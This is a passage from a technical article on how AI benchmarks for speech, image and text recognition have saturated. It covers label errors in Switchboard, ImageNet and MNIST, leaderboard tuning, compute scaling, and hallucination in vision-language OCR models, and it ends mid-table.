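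Hannun also objected that the calls lacked varied accents, noise, echoing rooms and overlapping voices, and that the record-setting systems were too slow and expensive to use. Michael Picheny, a co-author of IBM's 2017 paper, listed similar problems in the abstract for an April 2018 talk: accents, noise, speaking style, new subject areas and the many languages other than English. The abstract appears in Language Log's *All problems are not solved*.

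As an example of the difficulty, the same post cites a 2018 contest on working out who is speaking when. The winning system was wrong about half the time on some kinds of recording, even when it was told which stretches contained speech.

In *Is AI at Human Parity Yet?* (2022), Ian Beaver wrote that many users had yet to see the claimed parity with human transcribers. He cited error rates of 14 to 18% for five commercial services on podcasts in 2020, and 10 to 14% for cloud services on YouTube clips in June 2022. Average error rates were 32 to 59% for non-native speakers and 78 to 89% for people with speech disorders.

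Beaver took these figures from separate studies with different speakers and material, so the podcast and YouTube results do not form a trend. The figures for non-native and disordered speech are also too old to describe current systems. Together, the figures still show that parity on Switchboard did not carry over to other recordings at the time. Beaver noted that Microsoft's researchers had said so when they presented their work.

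### Accents and dialects

An average error rate can also hide large differences between groups of speakers. In 2020, Allison Koenecke and colleagues reported that commercial systems made more errors transcribing Black Americans than white Americans. Switchboard scores pool all speakers, so they could not have shown such a gap.

A speech recognition system can appear to match humans on an accent because the human transcribers were unfamiliar with it. Hannun reproduces a comparison in which Baidu's Deep Speech 2 and human transcribers both had trouble with accents from outside the United States. He suspected that the transcribers were mostly American and that people from each region would have done much better.

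Newer leaderboards include more varied speech but still report averages. The Open ASR Leaderboard, a public ranking of speech systems, now uses 159 hours of interviews from CORAAL, a collection of African American speech. It combines them with business calls and lectures in a single score. Without comparable interviews with white speakers, a lower score would not show whether the gap Koenecke and colleagues found has narrowed.

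### Error rates in 2026

*Open ASR Leaderboard* (Srivastav, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) describes the ranking, which is run by Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, together with outside researchers. By 27 March 2026 the ranking covered 86 systems, all scored by the same program. One track averages results across eight sets of short English clips, including audiobooks, meetings and speeches in the European Parliament. Another uses long English recordings, and a third covers German, French, Italian, Spanish and Portuguese.

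OpenAI's Whisper Large v3, a widely used system from late 2023, gives a rough starting point for measuring progress on each track.

| Test | Earlier error rate | Best error rate | Share of errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switchboard, official scoring | 8.0% (2015) | 4.3% (2021) | 46% |
| CallHome | 11.0% (2016) | 6.8% (2021) | 38% |
| 2003 telephone calls, Fisher half | 18.5% (2011) | 5.9% (2021) | 68% |
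| Short English clips | 7.44% (Whisper, 2023) | 5.42% (March 2026) | 27% |
| Long English recordings | 11.2% (Whisper, 2023) | 7.32% (March 2026) | 35% |
| Five European languages | 4.81% (Whisper, 2023) | 2.67% (March 2026) | 44% |

Whisper handles 99 languages and may not have been the best system of its day on every track, so the last three rows probably overstate how much the best systems improved. Even so, the improvement is substantial for a little over two years.

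Progress has come closest to flattening on short English clips. The Decoder's *Open ASR Leaderboard tests more than 60 speech recognition models* reports a best score of 5.63% in an earlier edition, only 0.2 points above the later record. In March 2026 the top three systems, from Cohere, Zoom and IBM, were within 0.1 points of one another.

Differences that small may not mean much. Oh (2026), in *Position*, examined ten public leaderboards from several fields, including audio, and applied three tests to each pair of leading models. The gap between the models had to be more than negligible relative to the variation across tasks, the winner had to lead on more than 60% of the tasks, and the order had to hold when up to a fifth of the tasks were removed. More than half of the comparisons failed at least one test. On a track with eight data sets, a lead that disappears when one set is removed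 would fail the third test.

A good score on short clips does not guarantee a good score on long recordings. NVIDIA's Canary Qwen had an error rate of 5.63% on short clips, compared with Whisper's 7.44%, but both had 11.2% on long recordings. ElevenLabs' Scribe v2 ranked seventh on short clips and first on long recordings. Scores on long recordings depend partly on how much audio a model can process at once and how software splits the recording. Long recordings also tend to contain more hesitations and restarts.

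All the test sets on the European track consist of people reading aloud, while the English ones include spontaneous talk. The 2.67% result is therefore not evidence that machines recognize German or Spanish better than English.

### More languages, and language models that listen

Some systems now accept far more languages than any leaderboard covers. Meta's Omnilingual ASR accepts 1,676, and its largest version had error rates of 4.39% on the five European languages and 8.14% on short English clips, the latter worse than Whisper's.

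Speech models often lose some English accuracy when they add languages. When NVIDIA extended its Canary model from 4 languages to 25, the English error rate rose from 6.50% to 7.15%. A flat or rising English error rate can therefore accompany a real gain elsewhere. But the number of languages a system accepts doesn't measure how well it transcribes them. Results on five large European languages are also a poor guide to accuracy on the other 1,600.

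Six of the ten best systems on short English clips now attach a speech encoder to a large language model, a network trained on huge amounts of text. The encoder converts sound into numbers, and the language model uses them to write the transcript. One of these systems, Microsoft's Phi 4 Multimodal, is a general-purpose model that can also work with text and images. Its error rate is 6.02%.

Systems built on a language model do not always rank first. Cohere's Transcribe, which led the English track, uses a decoder that was not already trained on text. But Mistral's Voxtral, another language model with a speech encoder, had the best score on the European track among systems with openly available weights, at 3.70%.

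Speed has improved even more than accuracy. The networks in Microsoft's 2016 system each needed more than a second to transcribe one second of speech, and the full system combined several. Cohere's model transcribes about 525 seconds of speech per second. The newer test used a much faster chip and processed many clips at once, which accounts for part of the difference. Still, Hannun's objection that the best systems were too slow to use no longer holds.

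### Used up, improving or stuck

The Switchboard benchmark is no longer a useful measure of progress in speech recognition. Since at least 2022, the best systems have been so close to its ceiling that corrections to the reference transcripts matter more than improvements to the software. Errors kept falling elsewhere, including on long recordings and in other languages, so the leveling off on Switchboard does not show a plateau in speech recognition as a whole.

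It is less certain that CallHome has reached its ceiling. IBM's system matched the best human score on it in 2021, but matching one transcriber is not enough to show this. Checking the CallHome transcripts, as was done for Switchboard, would help settle the question.

Progress on the short English clips is harder to judge. Record scores now improve slowly, and faulty transcripts could be hiding some gains, as they did on Switchboard. Tuning to the test would instead make systems look better than they are. Lebryk, Bezzam and Baird warn in *Measuring benchmark optimization in speech recognition* that models can learn the patterns of a public benchmark without getting better at the underlying task.

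According to Hugging Face's *Adding Benchmaxxer Repellant to the Open ASR Leaderboard* (2026), the leaderboard's organisers added private English recordings with several accents in May 2026 to discourage tuning to the public test sets. The headline average still uses only the public sets. If a system improves on the public clips but not on the private ones, its gain probably comes from such tuning.

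The leaderboard's cleaning rules also delete fillers such as "uh" and "mhm" before scoring, so the mistake that most distinguished Microsoft's system from the human transcribers in 2016 no longer counts. That makes sense for producing a readable transcript, but less so for a system that has to detect when a speaker has finished.

The largest remaining errors are in the conditions that Hannun and Picheny listed. Jurafsky and Martin give a rough error rate of 25.5% for dinner parties recorded with distant microphones, about 18 times their rate for clean audiobooks. None of the leaderboard's twelve data sets focuses on children or people with speech disorders, so even a perfect average would not show how well systems recognize their speech.

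The error rates for dinner parties and in Beaver's survey are high, but single figures cannot show whether recognition of noisy group conversation or disordered speech has stopped improving. They do show that there was plenty of room for improvement when the best-known speech benchmark had almost none.

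## Image recognition since ImageNet passed the human score

Image recognition passed its usual human baseline in 2015, more than a year before Microsoft made the same claim for telephone speech. Record scores on ImageNet improved for several more years, then almost stopped rising. Researchers have since built a new test set from new photographs, relabelled the old one more than once, and examined the best systems' errors one by one. Their work makes it possible to estimate how much of the slowdown comes from the test itself.

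### From AlexNet to ResNet

In the first ImageNet contest, in 2010, the best system had a top-5 error of 28.2%, according to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020). AlexNet, a deep convolutional network built at the University of Toronto, won in 2012 with 15.3%. A convolutional network applies the same small filters to every patch of an image, so once it has learned to detect an edge or a tuft of fur in one place, it can detect one anywhere in the image.

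The winning error fell to about 11% in 2013 and to 6.7% in 2014, when Google's GoogLeNet won. Microsoft's ResNet won in 2015 with 3.57%. Very deep networks had been hard to train, and ResNet eased the problem by having each group of layers compute a correction to its input instead of a new output, which made it possible to train a network with 152 layers. One such network had an error of 4.49% by itself, and the winning entry combined several networks.

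Researchers have kept reporting top-1 accuracy on the contest's 50,000 validation images since it ended. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues measured 56.5% for AlexNet and 82.9% for the best model of 2018 (*Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, 2019). Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues list 88.4% for Noisy Student, a Google network (*Are we done with ImageNet?*, 2020). Two years later the record was about 91%, the figure Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues give for Google's CoCa (*When does dough become a bagel?*, 2022). The best of the ten models that Volkov, Kisel and colleagues tested, EVA-02, reached 91.3% (*Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, 2026).

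| Year | Model | Top-1 accuracy | Top-1 error | Error removed since the row above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | AlexNet | 56.5% | 43.5% | – |
| 2015 | ResNet-152 | 78.2% | 21.8% | 50% |
| 2018 | PNASNet | 82.9% | 17.1% | 22% |
| 2019 | Noisy Student | 88.4% | 11.6% | 32% |
| 2022 | CoCa | 91.0% | 9.0% | 22% |
| 2024 | EVA-02 | 91.3% | 8.7% | 3% |

The last two rows are not strictly comparable, because Volkov and colleagues left out 1,886 photographs that show nothing from ImageNet's 1,000 categories. A model outside their ten may also have a slightly higher score. Neither point much affects the finding that the record has stood at about 91% since 2022.

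### What the 5.1% stands for

The usual human baseline comes from one annotator, Andrej Karpathy, who was then a doctoral student at Stanford. He recalls on his website that the job required custom software and learning a lot about dog breeds, and that people now jokingly call him the "reference human" for ImageNet. GoogLeNet got 6.8% of the same test images wrong, about 25 more images than he did.

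Karpathy reports in *What I learned from competing against a ConvNet on ImageNet* that the network had more trouble than he did with small objects, photo filters and abstract depictions, while he had more trouble telling similar breeds apart and remembering which categories existed. His 5.1% error rate therefore measures how well one diligent person learned a particular catalogue of 1,000 categories, and is a poor guide to how well people see.

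People who have not studied the image categories do much worse. AI Impacts, a group that gathers evidence about the future of AI, had five people try the task with Karpathy's interface and no time limit. They got between 74% and 89% right, with a median of 81%. AI Impacts used that median as the untrained human level and Karpathy's score as the trained level. AlexNet passed the untrained level in 2012 and ResNet passed the trained level in 2015, three years later. Progress from an early convolutional network in 1998 to the untrained level had taken more than 14 years.

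The figure of three years is rough because the untrained level was estimated from five acquaintances. If the standard is instead the best of the five, or the lightly trained contest annotator who got 12.0% wrong, machines reached it in 2013 and the interval is two years. The starting date of 1998 is even less certain, and AI Impacts concedes that it does not know when the first successful image classifier appeared. But the interval is short under any of these choices, so a system that has just matched beginners may be only a few years from matching a specialist.

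### A slowdown that came from the scale

In 2017 Sarah Constantin, who blogs as srconstantin, plotted ImageNet accuracy by year and saw it level off as machines approached human scores. She thought the curve might be S-shaped and that deep learning could be nearing its limits on this task. She wrote that accuracy was growing more slowly than the computing power behind it, perhaps because image recognition was nearly solved.

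Constantin withdrew the claim after someone pointed out that the accuracy scale alone could produce such a curve. In a follow-up, she plotted the negative logarithm of the error instead, and ImageNet progress from 2010 to 2016 looked roughly like a straight line, with a jump in 2012. Six other image benchmarks also showed rising trends, with the possible exception of MNIST. She concluded that doing more of the same should bring steady gains, at least for a while.

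The contest results support her view. The winning error fell from 28.2% in 2010 to 3.57% in 2015, halving about three times. Top-1 error also kept falling after her correction, by more than half between 2015 and 2022.

The flat stretch since 2022 also appears on a logarithmic scale. If top-1 error had kept falling at its average pace from 2015 to 2022, it would have reached about 5.4% by 2026, but the best model that Volkov and colleagues tested had an error of 8.7%.

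### Testing the models on fresh photographs

ImageNet has been in use for so long that researchers may have tuned their models to its particular pictures. To check, Recht and colleagues built a second test set of 10,000 new images, as similar to the first as they could make it. They took pictures uploaded in roughly the same period to Flickr, the photo-sharing site the original team had used, and gave online workers the original instructions for checking them.

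"Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?" tested existing models on new images collected by following ImageNet's original procedure. Every model scored 11 to 14 points lower than on the original test set. The best one fell from 82.9 to 72.2% in top-1 accuracy and from 96 to 90% in top-5 accuracy, a loss equal to about five years of progress.

The drop had three possible causes: bad luck in sampling, tuning to the old images, or a difference in difficulty between the two sets. With 10,000 images, sampling error is at most about 1 point, far too little. Tuning would have hurt the newest models most, since they came after the most rounds of trial and error on the same pictures. Recht and colleagues found the opposite. The ranking of the models hardly changed, and the accuracies closely followed a straight line:

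new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2 points.

A model that improves from 70 to 80% on the old images goes from 57.5 to 68.6% on the new ones, a slightly larger gain.

The remaining explanation is that the new photographs were harder. When the team kept only the easiest of their candidate photographs, the scores almost exactly matched the original ones. Beyer and colleagues mention a later analysis that traced the gap to a statistical bias in how the team had selected its pictures. Wrong labels probably contributed too. Volkov and colleagues estimate that the new set contains at least 436 more mislabelled images than ImageNet's own error rate would produce, which could explain about 4 points of the drop.

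The experiment is good evidence that progress up to 2018 was real. It also weakens any claim about human-level vision based on a single score, because a small change in how people chose the photographs moved the results by five years' worth of progress.

### Relabelling the old photographs

The original ImageNet team searched the web for each category's name and asked workers whether each picture showed that category. A worker asked only "is this a quill?" may well say yes to a picture of a feather boa.

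Beyer and colleagues, at Google and DeepMind, had people choose among several labels at once. They started with 19 models and kept six whose predictions together covered nearly all the plausible labels. If all six models' predictions matched the original label, the team kept it. For the other 24,889 images, five raters went through the candidate labels and marked each one as present, absent or uncertain. A statistical model combined their answers, giving more weight to reliable raters. This produced 57,553 labels for 46,837 images, and the team discarded the remaining 3,163 images because they had no labels left.

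The original labels were right 90.0% of the time when scored against the new ones. Two recent models scored slightly higher, at 90.5% and 90.6%, so their predictions matched what people saw in the pictures better than the original labels did. Gains on the original labels also came with smaller gains on the new ones than before. An extra point went with 0.86 points among the weaker half of the models, but only 0.51 among the stronger half.

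Most ImageNet pictures of desktop computers also contain a monitor, a keyboard and a desk, so more than one label is correct. A system that named one of the correct objects at random would match the original label about 30% of the time, but two of the strongest models matched it 71% of the time. They had learned which correct answer the ImageNet procedure tended to record, a skill that is of no use outside the benchmark.

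### Expert review of the remaining errors

Vasudevan and colleagues, mostly at Google, examined the remaining errors. They used a part of the validation set for which an earlier team had listed all acceptable labels. Their own large network scored 96.3% on these images, with 676 apparent errors. Five of the researchers reviewed those errors, debating the hard cases and sometimes looking for further evidence. In one case they confirmed that a yellow car was a taxi by identifying the city from a bridge in the background.

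The reviewers threw out 298 of the network's 676 errors (44%) because its answer was acceptable, the picture was unclear or the label was faulty. This raised its score to 97.9%. In nearly two thirds of the remaining 378 errors, the network confused similar things, such as two breeds of dog. But the reviewers rated about 40% of the 378 as major, meaning that someone who knew the categories would find them obviously wrong. In one of these, the network called a piece of dough a jigsaw puzzle.

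A second network, with 90.9% top-1 accuracy, scored 98.6% after the same review. It corrected 209 of the first network's mistakes but made 170 new ones, a net gain of only 39, so the two top models differ mainly in which images they get wrong.

Vasudevan and colleagues also compared this network with the best of five trained people on 1,000 images. The network was right on 98.6% and the person on 97.4%. The network's lead came entirely from animals and other organisms, where it scored 98.4% and the person 95.4%. On objects, the person scored slightly higher, at 99.0% to the network's 98.8%. Much of what people lack on ImageNet is knowledge of species, which fits Karpathy's account of his own mistakes.

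### How much of the error belongs to the test

The 2026 relabelling by Volkov and colleagues, at the Czech Technical University in Prague, is the most thorough so far. Seven trained annotators went through all 50,000 images, working on groups of related categories and drawing a box around each object that stood out at first viewing. They judged about 12% of the original labels wrong, including those on the 3.8% of images that show nothing from the 1,000 categories. A third of the images show objects from more than one category.

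These labels are not perfect either. The annotators were not experts on wildlife, and they are still checking their work. In an earlier trial on images where the language model GPT-4o gave a different answer from theirs, they accepted or added its answer about half the time.

Still, the new labels give a usable estimate of the benchmark's ceiling. Of the 48,114 images with at least one valid object, about 4,150 have a wrong original label. A system that always gave a correct answer would therefore match the original labels at most 91.4% of the time. EVA-02 matches them 91.3% of the time. Scored against the original labels, the benchmark has no room left to show better recognition, and a model can pass 91.4% only by reproducing some of the labelling mistakes.

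EVA-02 already reproduces many of the wrong labels. Its accuracy on the new labels is 91.4%, almost the same as on the original ones, because two large effects cancel out. On about 1,400 images, EVA-02 gave an acceptable answer that the original label had counted as an error. But it must also have matched a wrong label on at least 1,370 images, because its score on the original labels is that much higher than the correctly labelled images alone could have given it. It probably learned to do this from the training images, which people labelled by the same procedure.

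The first group alone makes up a third of EVA-02's roughly 4,170 errors on the original labels. The true share is higher, because the model was also marked wrong when it named an object other than the labelled one in a picture that shows several. Based on the published accuracies, the share is at most about two thirds.

The expert review gives a higher figure. Vasudevan and colleagues' first network had a top-1 error of 10.5%, which fell to 2.1% when they accepted any correct label and set aside the dubious cases. That would mean about four fifths of its apparent error came from faults in the test. This share is probably too high. The reviewers could see the network's answer, which may have made it seem more plausible, and they examined only the answers that had been marked wrong, so answers that matched a wrong label by luck still counted as correct.

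So between a third and four fifths of the best models' remaining ImageNet errors come from flaws in the test. The rest are real mistakes, but obvious blunders are rare. The network that Vasudevan and colleagues reviewed in full made 155 major mistakes, fewer than one per hundred images. From these they picked 68 that at least three of four strong models had got wrong. A version of CoCa that had not been used in the selection got 42 of the 68 right.

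### The price of a smaller error

Another explanation for the flat stretch is that further progress has become too expensive. The fullest version of this argument comes from Thompson, Greenewald and colleagues, in *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning*, a paper from 2020 that they updated in 2022. They fitted the ImageNet results of 80 models to the equation

log(1/error) = α + β · log(computation)

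and found β to be about 0.08. The error then falls in proportion to computation raised to the power −0.08, so halving it takes 2^(1/0.08) = 2^12.5 times as much computation, or more than 5,000 times. The uncertainty in the fit allows anything from 1,500 to 17,500 times.

In theory, halving the prediction error takes at least 16 times the computation. Error falls at best with the square root of the number of training examples, so halving it takes at least four times the data. Networks of this kind also need more weights as the data grow, so computation rises with the square of the data. The observed figure is more than 300 times the theoretical minimum.

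Constantin's straight line and this one are nearly the same. If computing power grows by a fixed factor every year, an error that falls steadily on a logarithmic scale over time also falls steadily with the logarithm of computation. She found the line reassuring because she assumed that computing would keep getting cheaper. Thompson and colleagues point out that much of the extra computation came from running more chips for longer, which raises costs about as fast as computation. AlexNet trained on two graphics processors for five or six days, while a record-setting system in 2020 used 2,048 processor cores for 11 days.

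They also estimated how much computation it would take to cut the top-1 error from 9% to 5%. The more optimistic of their two projections was 567 times as much as the best models of 2022 had used, or about 10²⁶ operations, at a cost on the order of a billion dollars. They did not expect anyone to pay this, and argued that progress would stall unless methods became more efficient. Methods were improving, and three years of better algorithms helped about as much as a tenfold increase in computation. At that rate, algorithms alone would take about eight years to match a 567-fold increase.

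The best error has stayed near 9% since 2022, but this is only weak support for Thompson and colleagues. By the 2026 labels, even a system that always answered correctly would have an error of at least 8.6% on the images with a valid object. Better vision therefore could not have reached the 5% target on this benchmark, however much was spent, and missing the target is little evidence about whether more computation still improves recognition.

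Faulty labels also make reducing error appear to require more computation than it does. Between AlexNet and CoCa, the measured error fell from 43.5 to 9%, a factor of 4.8. If, for illustration, 5 percentage points of every model's error came from the labels, the avoidable error fell from 38.5 to 4%, a factor of 9.6. The same increase in computation would then have produced twice the improvement, and each halving of the avoidable error would have required about 400 times as much computation instead of more than 5,000. A factor of 400 is still large, so the general argument about computation holds, but its most dramatic numbers depend on a test that was nearing the limit of what it could measure.

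### Image recognition beyond ImageNet

ImageNet scores also no longer reflect what current models can do with a picture. In Volkov and colleagues' tests, OpenAI's GPT-5.4, a general-purpose model that accepts text and images, matched 72.5% of the original labels, about the same as a specialised network from 2014. The new labels raised its score to 77.6%. Models trained on the original labels gained at most 1.2 points, because they had learned to reproduce those labels.

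Models of this kind are close to human experts on questions about diagrams, charts and tables. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey of the field, gives results for MMMU, a set of college-level questions that combine text with pictures. By February 2026, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had scored 88.2%, just below the best human expert's 88.6%. GPT-5.2, an earlier relative of GPT-5.4, scored 86.7%. The questions also require subject knowledge and reasoning, so high scores do not prove that the models recognize images equally well.

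To test recognition without the rest of the photograph, Volkov and colleagues cut out the area inside each of their 96,051 new boxes, a third of the photograph on average, and showed the models only that piece. EVA-02's accuracy fell from 91.4% to 58.0%, while that of SigLIP2-g, a model that learned from pictures paired with captions, fell from 89.0% to 71.4%. Models trained on whole ImageNet photographs seem to rely heavily on an object's surroundings. Nobody measured how well people do on the same pieces.

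The models also lost accuracy on toys, drawings and other imitations of real objects. One specialised network dropped by almost 10 points and EVA-02 by 4, while the general-purpose models lost 1 to 2. With only 410 such pictures, a difference of 2 points could easily be chance.

Researchers have built further test sets to see whether models cope with pictures unlike their training data, a problem known as distribution shift. These include ImageNet-Sketch, which consists of sketches, and ObjectNet, which consists of photographs of objects in varied and difficult settings. Volkov and colleagues checked six such sets, including the one by Recht and colleagues, using images on which GPT-5.4 and SigLIP2-g gave the same answer. Their shared answer contradicted the official label on 9.0% of those images in ObjectNet and 13.4% in ImageNet-Sketch, compared with about 5% in the matching ImageNet categories.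 If both models tend to make the same mistakes on unusual pictures, these figures overstate the label errors. Even so, wrong labels explain part of the low scores on the harder sets.

Video is harder for models than still images. On Video-MMMU, which asks questions about educational videos, the best listed model answered 66% correctly in 2025, compared with 74.4% for people. After watching a video, human experts also improved by 33 points on related problems, while models improved by at most 16. But most of the listed models were already old or small, so these results are a weak guide to the best systems of 2026.

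The clearest remaining weakness is reading clocks with hands. The ClockBench test has 180 clock designs and 720 questions. People read the clocks correctly 90.1% of the time, while GPT-5.4, the best model in March 2026, scored 50.6%. When people were wrong, their median error was three minutes, while the models' median errors ranged from about one to three hours.

This large gap has been closing quickly. GPT-5 read 11.1% of the clocks correctly and GPT-5.2 read 15.0%, so most of the improvement came between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. Progress was uneven across companies. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 read only 8.9% correctly, though it was one of the strongest models of early 2026 on other tests.

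More examples alone do not seem to fix the problem. Stanford HAI describes a 2025 experiment in which Fu and colleagues gave models extra training on 5,000 artificial clock pictures. The models got better at reading familiar styles of clock, but not at reading clocks in real photographs or clocks with distorted dials or thinner hands. When a model mixed up the hour and minute hands, it also became worse at judging where they pointed. The results suggest that the models have difficulty combining several visual cues, a skill that a test with one label per photograph does not measure.

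## Text recognition, from handwritten digits to whole documents

Reading single handwritten digits is one of the oldest tasks for neural networks, and progress on MNIST, its best-known benchmark, has all but stopped. MNIST has 60,000 small grey images of digits for training and 10,000 for testing. In 1998 the best systems misread 0.7 to 0.8% of the test digits. According to records Constantin collected, the error rate fell to 0.4% within five years, to 0.23% within 15 and to 0.21% within 20. She concluded that deep learning might be close to its limits on this task too.

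The record for handwritten digit recognition fell from 70 or 80 errors to 40, then 23, then 21. A count of 21 varies by chance by about √21, or between 4 and 5, so the last drop of two errors is no evidence of better recognition.

Comparing two systems on the same digits allows a finer test, which Yadav and Bottou (2019), in *Cold Case*, work out. Only the digits on which exactly one system fails matter. If the older system alone misses a digits and the newer one alone misses b, the newer one is better with 95% confidence when

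a − b ≥ 1.7 · √(a + b).

A lead of four digits is enough in the most favourable case, when b is zero, but a lead of two is never enough because it is less than 1.7 · √2, or about 2.4.

Some of the 21 errors are probably due to wrong labels. Northcutt and colleagues had workers check 100 suspicious test digits, and the workers rejected the labels of 15. They agreed on a different digit for 10 of these, accepted neither the label nor the suggested alternative for three, and reached no majority for two. If the record system read those 10 correctly, it really misread at most 11 digits, and perhaps only 6. *Confident Learning (2019)* also reports blatant label errors among the training digits.

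The test is also effectively smaller than its digit count. Nearly half of the digits come from 48 US Census Bureau employees, who wrote so neatly that their digits add little to the error count. High school students wrote the rest.

MNIST's creators had prepared 60,000 test digits but released only 10,000, and the others were lost until Yadav and Bottou reconstructed them. Their best network had an error rate of 0.24% on the official digits and 0.32% on the other 50,000. The networks ranked in nearly the same order on both sets, so decades of reuse had made the scores slightly too good without favouring the wrong methods. The official test is saturated, and people can read essentially all of its digits, as the textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) notes. The flat curve therefore shows only that systems have nearly matched people on a very easy task.

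### Lines of handwriting and words in photographs

The IAM database is a harder test, made up of English sentences handwritten by 657 people. Systems usually read it one line at a time. Recent networks get fewer than 4% of characters wrong, according to *Comparative Analysis of Liquid Neural Networks and LSTM for Sequential Pattern Recognition* (2026). That is very good by the field's rules of thumb.

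IAM can at least separate strong methods from weak ones. *Scaling State-Space Models from Lines to Paragraphs* (2026) tested a network of a newer design, which had a character error rate of 8.21%, worse than every published system in the comparison. The avoidable share of the best systems' remaining error depends on how many reference transcripts are faulty.

Progress has also slowed on reading words cropped from photographs, such as those on shop signs. *OCR in the Foundation Model Era* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026), a survey of optical character recognition (OCR), or reading text by machine, reports results on IIIT5K, a test of 3,000 such words. Accuracy rose from 82.9% in 2015 to 97.0% in 2022 and 97.7% in 2024. The last gain was only 0.7 points, but it removed nearly a quarter of the remaining errors.

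### From a pipeline to a page reader

For decades, most systems read whole pages with a pipeline of separate programs. One found the lines of text and cut them out, a second turned each line into characters, and a third used a dictionary or language model to correct unlikely words. Other programs handled tables and formulas, and a last step put everything in order. Engineers could test and replace each part by itself, but mistakes in one part carried over to the next. If the first program missed a line, no later one could restore it, and if it ran two columns together, the page could make no sense even when every word was right.

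A vision-language model can do the whole job at once. It resembles the speech systems that attach an encoder to a language model, except that its encoder takes in image patches instead of sound. The language model writes out the page with markup for headings, tables and formulas, predicting each piece from the image and the text so far.

Resolution was an early obstacle. Encoders built for photographs took images 224 to 384 pixels across, while an A4 page scanned at 300 dots per inch is about 2,500 pixels wide. Newer encoders accept larger images or split the page into tiles. Nougat, a model from 2023, could transcribe complete pages of scientific papers. Other recent systems are hybrids that divide the page into regions and then use a vision-language model to read each one.

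The newer methods are much more accurate on poor images. Li and colleagues report a test in which people recaptured the same 1,355 pages in five ways, including scanning them, photographing them at an angle and warping the paper. PP-StructureV3, a pipeline, scored 84.7 out of 100 on the scans and 38.0 on the skewed pages. Every system in the comparison that used a vision-language model scored above 85 in all five conditions.

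### Text that is not on the page

When an older recogniser cannot make out a word, it often produces a jumble of letters, which a reader will notice. A language model is more likely to produce a real word that fits the sentence. Gardella et al. (2026), in *When Low CER is Not Enough*, call an error a hallucination if the text is plausible but unsupported or contradicted by the image. This includes adding a suitable word that the writer never wrote, but not an ordinary misreading such as mistaking a faded "e" for a "c".

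*CHURRO* (2025), a study of historical documents, reports that a model identified an 18th-century Dutch page as a letter but could not read it, and output "Dit is een brief" ("This is a letter") instead of transcribing it.

Karamolegkou, Angleraud and colleagues (2026), in *Reading or Guessing?*, tested how far models rely on the image by altering characters in printed Ancient Greek and Arabic editions. In both languages, all five vision-language models strayed further from the displayed text than either of the two traditional systems. On ordinary scans, the vision-language models also made errors that the traditional systems did not, such as repeating text endlessly or switching to another script.

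Character error rates hide this problem because, like word error rates, they don't measure how misleading an error is. In *Democratizing the medieval English legal tradition* (2026), an older type of network made slightly more errors on court rolls than TrOCR, a model with a pretrained language component. People who examined the transcripts found the older network's errors easier to spot and correct.

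A benchmark can miss hallucinations. A programming mistake had kept blank pages out of the training data for olmOCR 2, a model from October 2025 that transcribes document pages, and it invented text when given a blank page. Fixing the mistake and retraining the model did not change its benchmark scores.

*Lighthouse* (2026), an assistant for exploring civil rights archives, uses error-ridden transcripts from 2018 instead of new ones made with a vision-language model, because its developers would rather lose information than fabricate it.

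Training can make a text-recognition model rely less on guessing from context. Li and colleagues report that MonkeyOCRv2's accuracy on scrambled text, where context is of little help, rose from 55.4% to 72.1% when its encoder learned to reproduce the image as well as the text.

### Comparisons with human transcribers

People also skip lines and guess at words, so the risk of invented text has to be compared with human transcribers' errors. *Multimodal LLMs for Historical Dataset Construction from Archival Image Scans* (2025) compares Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro with two research assistants on printed German patent lists from 1877 to 1918. The model transcribed one page from each of 41 volumes, and the assistants split the same pages between them. The model was closer to the correct text on 27 pages and the assistants on 13, with one tie.

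The assistants had skipped entries and swapped digits in patent numbers. After a second model rejoined split entries, the automatic transcript contained acceptable versions of 1,378 of the 1,385 entries, compared with 1,358 for the assistants. But Gemini completed one entry with four words that were not on the page, and in another it replaced "Versteinung" (petrification) with "Verkoksung" (coking).

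The researchers had refined the model's instructions on the same 41 pages, which probably gave the model some advantage. The assistants needed a reading aid for the Gothic type, so they are a fair baseline for ordinary academic work but not for expert transcription. The two methods differed much more in time and expense than in accuracy. Transcribing all 9,562 pages by hand would have taken about 19,000 hours, while the model took less than a day and cost about $1,200.

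People still lead on difficult handwriting. On *WildHandBench* (2026), a test of messy handwritten pages, they scored 77.1 and the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, 71.9. The overall score averages three parts:

| Part of the test | People | Best model |
|---|---|---|
| Text | 69.9 | 75.7 |
| Tables | 74.8 | 60.4 |
| Formulas | 86.6 | 79.4 |

The model's lead over people on text may come partly from following the required format more closely. People lead most clearly on tables, where a transcriber has to work out which cells belong together. Both people and models made errors by guessing from context, which accounted for about half of the human errors and at least 63% of each model's.

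Human transcripts are sometimes too uncertain to serve as a baseline. In *The American Medical Directory Panel*, Dahl, Li and colleagues (2026) used commercial OCR and hand-checkable rules to recover about 97% of the records that people had typed from an old directory of physicians. Nobody knows how many errors the typists made, so the figure measures agreement with their transcripts, not accuracy.

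### Whole pages

The most widely used benchmark for complete pages is OmniDocBench. Its current version, 1.6, has 1,651 pages, including academic papers, newspapers and handwritten notes. *OvisOCR2 Technical Report* (2026) explains that the overall score averages three measures: how closely the text matches the reference, how well the table structure matches, and how many formula symbols are right. Version 1.6 added harder pages and changed the matching rules for formulas, so its scores can't be compared with those of earlier versions, as *Infinity-Parser2 Technical Report* (2026) warns.

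Scores on version 1.6 are already very high. GLM-OCR, from February 2026, scores 95.2, and TeleOCR, from August, scores 96.9, narrowing the gap to 100 by about a third in six months. But in *Xiaomi-OCR-0 Technical Report* (2026), three leading systems scored within 0.3 points of one another. One reads the whole page at once and the other two first divide it into regions, so the benchmark does not clearly show which design is better.

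The highest achievable score on OmniDocBench is also below 100, because a correct transcription can lose points when its table markup differs from the reference as code but looks identical on the page. The best systems are probably close to that ceiling, although this is hard to confirm without measuring it.

Results are very different on new pages. *How Far Is Document Parsing from Solved?* (2026) introduces PureDocBench, a test built from 1,475 new documents that language models wrote as web-page code. The code also supplied the answer key. The researchers scored 58 models on clean images of the pages, digitally degraded versions, and real captures, such as phone photographs of printouts and compressed screenshots.

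| System | OmniDocBench 1.6 | PureDocBench, clean | PureDocBench, real captures |
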